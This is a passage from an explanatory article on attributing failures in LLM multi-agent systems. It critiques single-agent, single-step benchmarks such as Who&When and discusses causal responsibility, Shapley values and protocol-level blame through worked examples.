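Most of these studies use benchmark tasks with known answers. In a December 2025 post, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) described working with IBM Research to apply MAST to ITBench, which is closer to office work but still a benchmark. Its agents handle incidents in computer systems. Commercial systems are harder to study because outsiders often can't see their traces. Cemri and colleagues tested programs written by Manus, a commercial agent, and found that 60% worked, but they left Manus out of their data because they couldn't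 reliably see how its agents had produced the programs.

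## Why can methods that name one agent and one step not describe these failures?

Failure counts show what tends to go wrong, but a developer repairing a particular run needs to know what went wrong in that run. Most failure attribution methods name one agent and one step because they assume the failure began with a mistake at one point. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe the usual picture in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems. An invented fact, a misrouted message or a wrong tool call spreads through later rounds until it is hard to see where it started. This describes error propagation well, but an interaction failure has no such first mistake, and the methods still return an agent and a step.

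### The task set by Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set the standard version of the task. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches, files or calculations. In 126 of them, a program assembled a team of agents for the question, and the traces have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps. A method receives the question and the trace, and must name the responsible agent and the step at which that agent made the decisive error.

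Three experts spent about 84 hours writing the labels used to score the methods. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to do the same. When the model read the whole trace at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it considered wrong, it named the right step 14.2% of the time. Both figures are averages over the two groups of traces, with and without the correct answer to the question. Averaged the same way, random choice would name the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12% of the time, so the model was hardly better than chance at finding the step.

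Later methods do better. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model draws a graph of which steps depended on which, then estimates how much correcting each suspect step would improve the outcome. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentLocate, in which one model names a culprit, three reviewers examine the choice, and their verdicts are used to retrain the first model. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduces a benchmark, TraceElephant, which also records what each agent was shown and lets a method rerun the system from a suspect step.

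| Method | Traces | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Who&When, all 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DCFA, best model | Who&When, 126 short traces | – | 53.2% |
| DCFA, best model | Who&When, 58 mostly longer traces | – | 24.1% |
| AgentLocate, best model | Part of the short traces | 69% | 38% |
| Rerunning method | TraceElephant, 220 traces | 66.7% | 33.3% |

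DCFA uses the correct answer to each question and AgentLocate doesn't, so these rows don't form a ranking. AgentLocate's percentages correspond to 29 and 16 correct labels out of 42, so one trace changes either percentage by more than two points.

Some of the remaining errors come from poor records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, no developer could assign responsibility reliably, because the traces contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. On TraceElephant, adding the missing information raised one method's step accuracy from 17% to 30%. Better logging can fix this problem, but the definition of a decisive error causes others that would remain even with perfect records.

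### The definition of a decisive error

Zhang and colleagues write *Z*(*τ*) = 1 if the run with trace *τ* failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Let *τ*′ be the trace we get by keeping all the earlier steps, replacing the mistaken action with a correct one, and letting the run continue. The mistake is decisive if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0. If several mistakes are decisive, the answer is the agent and step of the earliest one.

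For example, suppose a ten-step run contains three mistakes. At step 2 an agent misspells a search term but still finds the right page. At step 4 another agent copies the wrong figure from the page. At step 7 a reviewer, who should compare the figure with the page, approves it without looking. Correcting the spelling doesn't change the outcome, so step 2 is not decisive. Correcting either step 4 or step 7 makes the run succeed, so both are decisive. The answer is the earlier of the two, step 4, and the agent that copied the figure.

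Which error counts as decisive depends on how the run continues after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the spelling at step 2 would also correct the copying error at step 4, and the run would succeed. The decisive error would then always be the first mistake in the run, however harmless. The experts evidently didn't work that way, because their guidelines told them to blame the agent that made the most serious mistake, which need not be the earliest.

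AgentLocate's problem statement uses a stricter version, in which the same agents continue after the correction with the same behaviour and the same order of turns. Someone could run this experiment, but AgentLocate has a model estimate the result from the trace instead.

Finding a decisive step by correcting each step and rerunning the system from there would take many attempts, because language models can give different answers to the same input. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck each time a developer restarts it, whatever they correct. A developer who restarts a ten-step run once from each step has a 65% chance of at least one lucky success, and the step where that attempt began would look decisive.

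Even if the developer had unlimited reruns and could rule out luck, the definition would still fail in three situations, each of which can occur in a system with only two agents.

### When no single correction is enough

The simplest case is the payment that needed two approvals from agents that had both crashed.

| | Second approver approves | Second approver crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **First approver approves** | Paid | Not paid |
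| **First approver crashes** | Not paid | Not paid (what happened) |

If only one agent is corrected, the payment still isn't made, so neither crash is decisive and the definition gives no answer. AgentLocate's definition covers only runs in which at least one correction would work, yet the task based on it is to find the responsible agent and step in any failed run.

The same pattern can arise without a crash. Suppose two assistants arrange a meeting for their clients, and neither knows that the clients must sign a document together in person. Each assistant books a video call because the other proposed one. If only one assistant changes its booking to an office, its client will be there alone. The meeting works only if both bookings change, so correcting only one would not fix the failure.

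### When either correction would do

The copied figure and the careless reviewer give a different table.

| | Reviewer compares the figure with the page | Reviewer approves without looking |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent copies the right figure** | Right answer | Right answer |
| **Agent copies the wrong figure** | Right answer | Wrong answer (what happened) |

Either correction fixes the run. Choosing the earliest step picks the reviewer, but choosing the last missed chance would pick the other agent. The outcomes give no reason to prefer either rule, because the table would look the same if the two agents swapped places. Someone could also divide the blame between them, for instance with Shapley values from game theory, but an answer that names only one agent can't express a division.

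A trace from Who&When, described by Xia, Gao and colleagues, shows how this affects real labels. A user asked for an estimate, based on Wikipedia, of how much money could be earned by collecting bottles. One agent repeatedly failed to retrieve the price per bottle, and a later agent used an assumed price. The label marks the later agent as at fault. But a successful lookup would apparently also have fixed the run, and at an earlier step. The label therefore seems to depend on not counting the failed lookups as mistakes, which is a judgement about what the first agent should have managed.

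Two booksellers' programs drove a textbook's price above 23 million dollars because each set its price as a multiple of the other's. If either seller had charged a fixed price, the escalation would have stopped, so a method that names only one agent cannot fully describe the failure.

| | Bordeebook multiplies by 1.27 | Bordeebook charges $130 |
|---|---|---|
| **Profnath multiplies by 0.998** | Both prices climb into the millions (what happened) | $129.78 and $130 |
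| **Profnath charges $100** | $100 and $127.06 | $100 and $130 |

Changing either seller's rule would have stopped the climb, so the table gives no reason to blame one seller over the other. Blaming the earliest step doesn't help either, because nobody recorded the start of the loop. The first step in the trace belongs to whichever seller happened to change its price first after the recording began.

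The definition has another problem with this case, because it corrects one action and leaves the agents' behaviour unchanged. Suppose the run counts as a failure if profnath's price is above 1,000 dollars when the recording ends. If a correction resets that price to 106 dollars on one day and both programs then carry on as before, the price climbs by about 27% a day and passes 1,000 dollars on the tenth day. The correction therefore prevents the failure only if it comes within the last nine days of the recording, and the decisive error is the earliest of those steps, nine days before the end. If Eisen had kept recording for another week, the decisive error would have been a week later, although profnath's program did the same thing every day.

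### When every action was already correct

The supplier's two agents, each waiting for the other's confirmation, produce this table.

| | Schedule agent waits | Schedule agent sends without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract agent waits** | Nothing arrives (what happened) | Both documents arrive |
| **Contract agent sends without confirmation** | Both documents arrive | Both documents arrive |

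The outcomes match those in the case of the copied figure, with three successes and one failure. A program that only changed actions and reran the system couldn't distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what the agents were supposed to do. A reviewer that compares the figure with the page is doing its job, whereas a contract agent that sends its document without confirmation is disobeying its instruction.

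The definition starts from a mistake and replaces it with the correct action. Under its specification, the contract agent's correct action was to wait, and it waited. Replacing that action with the correct one changes nothing, so the rerun fails as before and the answer is again empty.

A method could still name one agent if it called an action correct whenever that action would have made the whole system succeed. AgentLocate's definition allows this, since it assumes an oracle, an all-knowing source that supplies the "ideal action" for each step. By that standard, both of the supplier's agents made a mistake, and whichever waited first is to blame. But the same standard would blame any agent that followed its instructions when disobeying them would have happened to help. A developer who acted on the verdict would train the contract agent to send documents without confirmation, which the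 supplier had forbidden.

There may be no step to name, because a trace records messages and actions, and an agent that waits may produce neither. The supplier's trace could contain only two instructions.

Who&When's guidelines told its experts to choose a single agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, and the prompt for the language models includes the same instruction. The labels the experts chose this way count towards the accuracy scores, so a method that correctly found no agent at fault in such a run would be marked wrong.

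### How newer work settles the difficult cases

Researchers have dealt with some of these problems by adding rules. When no single correction would make the run succeed, Wang and colleagues define the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which three agents tried to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on without checking at step 9, and the assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. The system answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick. Wang and colleagues say that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not fully fixed the run. DCFA chose step 12, where the correction had the largest effect.

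The rule works if failure comes in degrees, as when a report has five errors and a correction removes three. The meaning of a partial improvement is less clear when the right answer is a single character. DCFA has a model predict the corrected run, then measures how similar in meaning that run's answer is to the right one. In the payment case, correcting only one approval improves nothing, so the rule produces a tie between the two approvers.

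DCFA's actual calculation would break the tie, but only by the order of the steps. It corrects the steps cumulatively from the start of the trace and scores each step by the improvement its correction adds. Correcting the first approver adds nothing, and correcting the second as well gets the payment made, so the second approver receives all the blame. If the approvers had been asked in the opposite order, the other one would be blamed. When either correction alone would be enough, as with the copied figure, the first correction accounts for the whole improvement, so the earlier agent is blamed. These scores guide DCFA's search, and a model then makes the final choice among the candidates.

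When either of two corrections would have prevented the failure, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* blames the reviewer that missed its chance to make one. It defines the failure step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which is step 7 in the ten-step example. Zhang and colleagues' definition gives step 4 for the same trace. The same answer can therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

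Xia, Gao and colleagues found that methods often wrongly blame agents in late checking or retrieval roles, such as one called Verification Expert. They attribute this to earlier mistakes first becoming visible at those stages. Under TraceElephant's rule, however, blaming a verifier that missed an error is often correct, so some of these answers may be counted as wrong only because the conventions differ.

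TraceElephant's rule is sensible when some component has an explicit duty to check. It gives no guidance on a verification gap, where no component has that duty. In the online shop that charged 50 cents for a 50-dollar coat, any of four stages could have placed a test order, but none had been told to.

The formal version of the rule doesn't work for the supplier example either, because the step it returns has nothing to do with the circular instructions. Failure is inevitable at a step if every possible continuation from there ends in failure. If the two agents always obey their instructions, failure is inevitable before either has done anything, so the rule returns the first step in the trace, whoever took it. If the agents occasionally disobey, as language models do, success remains possible until the run ends, so the rule returns the last step.

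The benchmark's method for rerunning systems offers indirect evidence that, in practice, often no step fits the definition of a decisive error. After correcting a suspect step, the benchmark checks only whether the next three steps go as expected, and doesn't wait for the run to finish. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* explains that many failures stemmed from "systemic design issues", so correcting a step might not save the run. The paper gives no count of such cases, but when correcting the right step doesn't save the run, that step is not a decisive error in the original sense.

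### Experts who disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) drops the requirement that a failure be attributed to one agent and one step. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three hired experts independently read 289 traces. They could mark any number of steps in a trace as causes of the failure, and for each they wrote a reason and what the agent should have done instead.

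In up to about 60% of cases, pairs of experts disagreed about whether a step had caused the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. MP-Bench keeps all these steps and ranks them by the number of experts who marked them, so a developer can start with the steps that all three marked.

According to In and colleagues, analysts disagree because they have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. In their example, one analyst expects the team to search the web first, while another also accepts a team that starts by writing code. The first analyst can therefore blame a step that the second considers reasonable. They disagree about the specification, which the task left open, as much as about cause and effect.

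Some of the disagreement also comes from the study's design. In and colleagues deliberately gave the experts no guidance on how to interpret failures, and an expert who marks many steps will disagree with one who marks few even if both consider the same step the worst. TraceElephant's annotators, who had a shared definition and had to choose one step, agreed much more often. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like Cohen's kappa. But this agreement doesn't show that each run had one cause, because people can apply a shared rule consistently even when there are several.

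In and colleagues also argue that the single-answer assumption, not the models' ability, explains the poor results on Who&When. When they ran each model three times on a trace and ranked the steps by how often it named them, the rankings matched the experts' far better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short traces and 0.44 on long ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. These results are encouraging, but the scoring, the traces and the number of attempts changed along with the assumption, so we can't tell which change explains the better results.

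A ranked list suits runs in which correcting either agent would be enough, because both agents can appear on it. It suits the supplier's case less well. The experts could mark each agent's waiting as a cause and write that it should have sent its document, but the benchmark has no place for an entry about the combination of the two instructions. If they marked nothing because nobody made a mistake, there would be no ranking to score.

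### The case for a single label

A reasonable defence of these methods is that a label is a debugging tool and need not fully explain the cause. A developer with a trace of 130 steps needs somewhere to start reading. On the Magentic-One traces, GPT-4o identified the exact step only about 4% of the time when it read the whole trace, but it came within five steps 43% of the time, so even a wrong label can be a useful hint. Wang and colleagues likewise present the decisive error as the best point to repair a run, and say that their tool should assist human analysis, not replace it.

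Zhang and colleagues add that labels are more reliable in aggregate than individually. On the Magentic-One traces, all three of their methods identified the web-browsing agent as the faulty one most often, as did the experts. A developer could therefore have used any of the three methods to decide which agent to improve first, even though the methods were often wrong about individual runs.

Many failures do have a decisive step. When an agent copies a wrong figure and nobody has the job of checking it, correcting that step is the only way to fix the run. Likewise, most failure modes in MAST describe something that one agent can get wrong by itself. Even without guidance, all three of In and colleagues' experts picked out some of the same steps.

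The defence is stronger for these ordinary mistakes than for interaction failures, because adding up many labels removes random errors but not systematic ones. If the supplier's system deadlocks a thousand times and the contract agent always appears first in the trace, a method that selects the earliest step will select the contract agent a thousand times. The total would look like overwhelming evidence against an agent that followed its instruction every time. The label also makes debugging harder, because it leads the developer to examine the agent's prompt or model when the protocol is what needs to change.

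A method could avoid much of this if it could report that no single step was decisive. The developer would then know to look at how the agents were connected. None of the four benchmarks gives credit for that answer.

### Failures that the benchmarks leave out

The benchmarks can't measure how often the definition fails, because they exclude many of the runs in which it would. Who&When, TraceElephant and MP-Bench all assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. That excludes agents that act at the same moment, such as the dining philosophers who all pick up their left forks, or two agents that book the same hour on a machine. A trace could list simultaneous actions one after another, but which action counted as the earliest would then depend on the arbitrary order of the list.

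The tasks also have results that can be checked against a known answer or a set of software tests, and the runs come from agents working on one request for one user. This leaves out systems such as markets, where agents serve different owners and people may disagree about whether the outcome is a failure. Endless exchanges are also cut short. Zhang and colleagues limited the automatically assembled teams to 10 rounds and Magentic-One to 30, so a conversation that would never have ended looks like an ordinary run that stopped without the right answer.

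Aegis-Bench, which Xia, Gao and colleagues use as a second test, excludes interaction failures most completely. It contains 9,533 failed runs, produced by inserting 24,843 errors into the behaviour of particular agents, so every failure has at least one agent known to be at fault. This provides reliable labels at a scale that expert annotation can't match. But a method could score 100% on the benchmark without being tested on any system in which every agent followed its instructions.

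## Can a failure be divided among groups of agents?

A developer who can't attribute a failure to one agent may be able to attribute it to a group. When a payment needs two approvals and both approvers have crashed, the two crashes together are the cause. Theories of causation can identify such groups, and game theory can divide a result among their members. Researchers have begun to apply both methods to systems of agents.

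### Causes that matter only in combination

The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no vote passes that test, since ten votes would also have won, yet the votes plainly caused the victory. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with such cases in their definition of an actual cause, which Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, restate as three conditions:

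1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Some change to the other circumstances makes the outcome depend on the event. With that change in place, the outcome occurs if the event happens and doesn't occur if the event is different.
3. The cause includes nothing superfluous.

In an 11–0 vote, each vote is an actual cause of the result. If five of the other voters had chosen the loser, the result would have been 6–5, and changing any one of the six remaining votes would have changed the winner.

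Chockler and Halpern quantify this with an event's degree of responsibility, which is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0. Each voter has degree 1/6 for the 11–0 victory, and each voter on the winning side has degree 1 for a 6–5 victory. For the payment, the first approver's crash makes a difference to the outcome only if the second approver recovers, which is one other change, so each crash has degree 1/2. In the run where one agent copied a wrong figure and a reviewer approved it without looking, correcting either agent would have prevented the failure, so both have degree 1.

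An agent's degree of responsibility depends on which facts the analyst includes. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model contains only the two throws, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes that only Suzy's rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree is 0. Similarly, if two agents both tried to delete a file and the log showed the commands but not which one took effect, an investigator could wrongly split responsibility equally between them.

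Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent knew. An agent's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before it acted, weighted by their probability. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. A sales agent that quotes from an old price list in a folder named "current" may be fully responsible for the wrong quote, but its degree of blame is 0.01 if it had reason to think that only one such list in a hundred was out of date. Investigators may still argue about what the agent should have known, as lawyers do about a doctor who failed to check a patient's blood pressure.

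These definitions match human judgement fairly well. In experiments described in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than the simple test for a cause did. But Chockler and Halpern don't claim to measure moral responsibility, because they leave out intentions and the other actions open to the agent.

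### Dividing the result

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total. They sum to 1 for the payment and to 2 for the copied figure. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group, does have a fixed total. To apply it to a failed run, let *v*(*S*) be 1 if replacing the agents in the set *S* would have averted the failure, and 0 if not. Now replace the agents one at a time in a random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in *v* at the moment of its replacement. For *n* agents, the value of agent *i* is

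φᵢ = Σ [|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*)],

where the sum covers every set *C* of other agents, and |*C*| is the number of agents in the set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in *C* come before agent *i*.

The developer can replace two agents in only two orders. For the payment, replacing one approver changes nothing and then replacing the other averts the failure, so each approver gets 0 when replaced first and 1 when replaced second, an average of 1/2. For the copied figure, the first replacement averts the failure and the second adds nothing, so each agent again averages 1/2.

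The Shapley interaction index distinguishes the two cases. For two agents it is *v*({1, 2}) − *v*({1}) − *v*({2}) + *v*(∅), the effect of replacing both minus the separate effects of replacing each. The last term is the result when no agent is replaced, which is 0 for a failed run. The index is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the payment and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the copied figure. In a larger system, the index for two agents *i* and *j* is the weighted average of *v*(*C* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*C*) over the sets *C* of other agents, where each set has weight |*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 2)! / (*n* − 1)!.

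For comparison, the table also includes an ordinary component fault, in which a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K as 105K and a procurement agent orders the forecast amount.

| Failure | Replacements that avert it | Shapley values | Interaction | Degrees of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approvers crash | Only both together | 1/2 and 1/2 | +1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Wrong figure and careless reviewer | Either one | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1 | 1 and 1 |
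| Misread forecast | Only the forecaster | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

A developer who saw only the Shapley values would treat the payment and the copied figure alike. A developer who also saw the interaction would know to repair both approvers for the payment, but could choose the easier of the two repairs for the copied figure.

None of these numbers distinguishes the copied figure from the supplier's deadlock, because the two cases differ only in what the agents were supposed to do. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement of the definition that takes account of what is normal. Under it, a case where an agent defies its instruction could count as a less relevant comparison than one where a reviewer reads the page. But somebody has to supply the standard of normal behaviour, which for agents is usually the specification.

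### Tests on agents

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide a failure among the steps of one agent's run. The program returns to a step and reruns the same model from there to the end, many times, to measure how often the run still fails.

Testing steps one at a time gives wrong results when a failure needs two bad steps. If the other step stays bad, redrawing either one prevents the failure, so each seems fully responsible and their effects add up to about 2. If the program redraws the other step too, that step will probably be right the second time, so each seems irrelevant. Shah checked the Shapley method on an artificial run in which two steps both had to go wrong and a third didn't matter. The method gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, and the third about 0. The correct total was 0.91, so each of the two steps should have received 0.455.

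Shah's calculation is based on how often the run fails when a set of steps keeps its bad actions, whereas the table above is based on which repairs work. With two players, both give the same Shapley values, but the interaction has the opposite sign, so anyone comparing tools has to know which approach each uses.

Shah validated the method only on artificial cases with a known answer, and the players in it are steps taken by one agent. The same arithmetic would apply to several agents, but he didn't test that. Real tools are also a problem, because a program can't return to the moment before it sent a payment and try again. Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools.

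A common shortcut for judging each agent's contribution is to remove the agents one at a time and measure how much worse the result gets. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that this fails when agents duplicate each other's work. If two agents supply the same essential fact, the system still succeeds after losing either one, so both look unimportant.

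One method avoids reruns by having a language model read a single trace. The model starts from the parts of the final answer that earn points and works backwards to the agents that supplied what each part needed. For example, if agent B finds the key evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E writes the answer directly from B's version, then B and E each get half the credit and C gets none.

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on 50 medical questions, each answered by a team of three agents. They compared the results with Shapley values computed from every combination of agents. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.81 for their method, 0.58 for removing one agent at a time, and 0.48 for a language model that simply judged the agents' contributions. Their method needed about 14 model calls per question, compared with 96 for the full calculation.

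The agents in that experiment worked on separate parts and their results didn't interact, so it provides little evidence about interaction failures. The largest errors included cases in which several agents had jointly broken a requirement, which are closer to the payment case. The method also starts from the final answer, so it can't be used on a deadlocked system, which has none. In a second experiment, on four more complicated workflows, Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little to a good answer but could ruin it when they malfunctioned. An agent's share of the credit for a success is therefore not a reliable measure of its share in a failure.

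*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines Shapley values with estimated corrections. On the short traces in Who&When's labelled set, the method named the right step 36.2% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the best of the simple GPT-4o methods. On the long traces it scored 18.2% against 7.0%. It was worse than GPT-4o at naming the agent on short traces (48.5% against 54.3%). Without the Shapley values, it named the right step on short traces 24.5% of the time. The researchers set aside only a tenth of the 184 traces for testing, so the accuracies may rest on very few runs.

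They also tested whether the diagnoses help with repairs. For 50 failed runs, GPT-4o rewrote the suspect step according to the diagnosis, for instance by making a vague search more specific, and the system continued from there. The repaired runs succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random change. This is good evidence that the diagnoses are useful on ordinary tasks.

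Ma and colleagues' method can miss a joint cause. To choose the agent to blame, it multiplies each agent's Shapley value by the improvement expected from correcting that agent alone. If both approvers have crashed, correcting one improves nothing, so both score zero, even though their Shapley values would have given each half the blame. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has limits when a system has complex feedback loops or when agents fail together.

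*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) reports the joint effect as a separate number, a synergy index, which reached 0.461 on cooperative tasks. But the agents had learned by trial and error in simulated environments, so nobody yet knows how such an index would behave with teams of language models.

### Effects that pass through another agent

Dividing a failure may also require distinguishing what an agent does directly from how it changes what others do. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an AI that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override them.

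Suppose the AI suggests treatment C, the clinician accepts it, and the patient dies. If the AI had suggested treatment E, which was no better than C, the clinician would have distrusted it and given treatment F, which would have saved the patient. An investigator who looked only at the total effect might conclude that the AI should have suggested E.

To separate the two routes, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of events. The first is what actually happened. In the second, the AI suggests E and the clinician responds to that suggestion. In the third, the AI acts as it actually did, but the clinician acts as in the second version. The difference in outcome between the third version and the first is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician. In the example this is the whole effect, because in the third version the patient gets treatment F and survives.

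In simulations, including one of sepsis care, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that other agents' reactions often accounted for much of an action's effect. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) extends this analysis by separating out the part of the effect that passes through the patient's state.

The calculation needs a causal model of how every agent would react, including how random outcomes would have turned out had events gone differently. Recorded data alone generally can't determine this, so Triantafyllou and colleagues add an assumption about the randomness. For a team of language models, a developer would have to rerun the agents, which would give an estimate of how they usually react, not how they would have reacted in that particular run.

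### When nobody or everybody could have prevented it

Degrees and shares are less useful for finding which agent could have prevented the failure by itself. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. They call it a responsibility gap when no agent meets that test, and diffusion of responsibility when several do.

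If two factories pollute a river and it takes pollution from both to kill the fish, either factory could have saved them, so responsibility is diffuse. The copied figure and the supplier's deadlock have the same structure. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both the clemency board and the governor support it. If neither supports it, neither could have guaranteed clemency alone, so there is a gap in responsibility, as with the two crashed approvers.

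The order in which agents act can change who is responsible for a failure. Suppose two agents book the same hour on a machine with eight free hours, and neither can see the other's choice. Neither could be sure of avoiding a clash, so neither alone is responsible for it. If they book in turn and the later agent can see the earlier booking, it can always avoid a clash. It alone is then responsible if one occurs, and the failure is an ordinary component fault instead of an interaction failure.

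Having agents act in a fixed order doesn't close every responsibility gap. If the clemency board refuses first, the governor can't overrule it, and the board couldn't have made the governor agree. A fixed order doesn't remove diffusion of responsibility either, because an agent that could prevent the outcome when everyone acted at once can still prevent it when they take turns. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking a system for either problem is hard in general, even if each agent acts only once and in a fixed order, so there is probably no fast method that works for every system.

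### The cost of trying every combination

An exact Shapley calculation needs the result for every set of agents, which means 2ⁿ sets for *n* agents. Ten agents have 1,024 sets, and 20 have over a million. A language model may also succeed by luck, so each set needs several runs. With 20 runs per set, a team of ten would need 20,480 runs to explain one failure. Most tools instead sample some of the orders in which agents can be added to the group, which takes fewer runs but gives only an estimate. Chockler and Halpern prove that computing degrees of responsibility exactly is also hard in general.

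Even with unlimited runs, the shares depend on the choice of substitute. In the misread forecast case, the procurement agent's share is 0 if its substitute also orders whatever the forecast says. If the substitute instead compares each order with last month's and questions a tenfold jump, replacing the procurement agent alone prevents the failure. The shares then change from 1 and 0 to 1/2 each, and the interaction from 0 to −1, although the failed run is the same. The developer must therefore decide what a competent procurement agent would do, which is a decision about the specification.

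Shapley values can also miss a cause completely. Suppose the five dining philosophers all reach for the left fork first and deadlock, and a substitute would reach for the right fork first. Replacing any one to four agents prevents the deadlock, but replacing all five brings it back. The shares must add up to the effect of replacing everyone, which is 0, and the five agents are in identical positions, so each gets 0. If the agents are replaced one at a time in random order, the first replacement prevents the deadlock and the last restores it. Each agent is equally likely to be first or last, so the two effects cancel in its average. The degree of responsibility is 1 for each agent, which is more helpful here, but it doesn't show that the agents need different rules from one another.

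### Adding the rules to the list of players

All these calculations divide the failure among the agents or steps on a list, so they can't assign a share to the rules connecting them if the list leaves those rules out. The list can include the rules, since the mathematics allows a player to be anything a developer can replace. Jiang and colleagues mention existing methods that estimate the effect of single messages or of parts of a workflow.

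In the supplier's case, the players could be the contract agent, the schedule agent and the protocol. Suppose the replacement protocol has the contract agent send its document at once and the schedule agent wait for confirmation, and that any substitute agent obeys the instructions in force. Replacing a set of players then averts the failure exactly when the set includes the protocol. The protocol's Shapley value is therefore 1 and each agent's is 0, which matches the ordinary judgement of the case. If the players were only the two agents, and their substitutes still obeyed, both shares would be 0.

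The result is less clear if substitutes may disobey the specification, because replacing any of the three players averts the failure and each gets 1/3 of the responsibility. A developer who wants the protocol to receive its proper share therefore has to limit substitutes to behaviour that the specification allows.

Adding the protocol as a player also makes it easy to blame the protocol for everything. A rule requiring a person to confirm any unusually large order would have stopped the order for 105,000 units. With that rule as the replacement protocol, the forecaster that misread the chart gets only half the responsibility. The shares also depend on how finely the developer divides the protocol. If either of two possible new rules would have stopped the order, and each counts as a separate player, the forecaster's share drops to 1/3, although it made the same mistake. A developer could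 reduce this problem by allowing only replacement rules that the designers could reasonably have been expected to adopt, but deciding which rules qualify again takes judgement.

### Diffuse causation

Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework offers a simpler answer for failures in which nobody made a mistake. It distinguishes three reasons why an investigator may fail to find the agent that caused an outcome. The record may be incomplete, the record may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They call this third case diffuse causation. Better records help in the first two cases, but in their view, harm from diffuse causation "can only be attributed to the set of participating agents together".

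Attributing a failure to the whole set of participating agents avoids blaming an agent that did nothing wrong, but it is often less precise than it could be. If the supplier also had an agent that sent invoices, that agent would be a participant, but replacing it would change nothing and its Shapley value would be 0. Halpern and Pearl's requirement that a cause include nothing superfluous would also exclude it. The dining philosophers show that the whole set is not always the right thing to repair. Attributing the failure only to agents also leaves out the shared medium, such as a communication protocol or a marketplace, although Reid and colleagues say elsewhere in the framework that governance must take account of both the medium and the agents that use it.

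They recommend that organisations assign accountability for harm in advance to particular roles, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves its controls, rather than rely on the whole set. Accountability then doesn't depend on finding a decisive actor afterwards. The supplier could make one employee accountable for the instructions of both agents. That employee would have to deal with the customer who received nothing, even if a calculation divided the failure equally between the two agents.

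## Can a failure be attributed to a protocol or a control loop?

When the list of players included the supplier's protocol, the calculation attributed the whole deadlock to the protocol. This worked because the developer already suspected the protocol and had a replacement ready. Industries such as aviation have long needed a way to find the missing rule, because they have also had accidents in which no part broke. Their engineers developed methods for working out how a system got out of control, and a few researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI.

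### Accidents without a broken part

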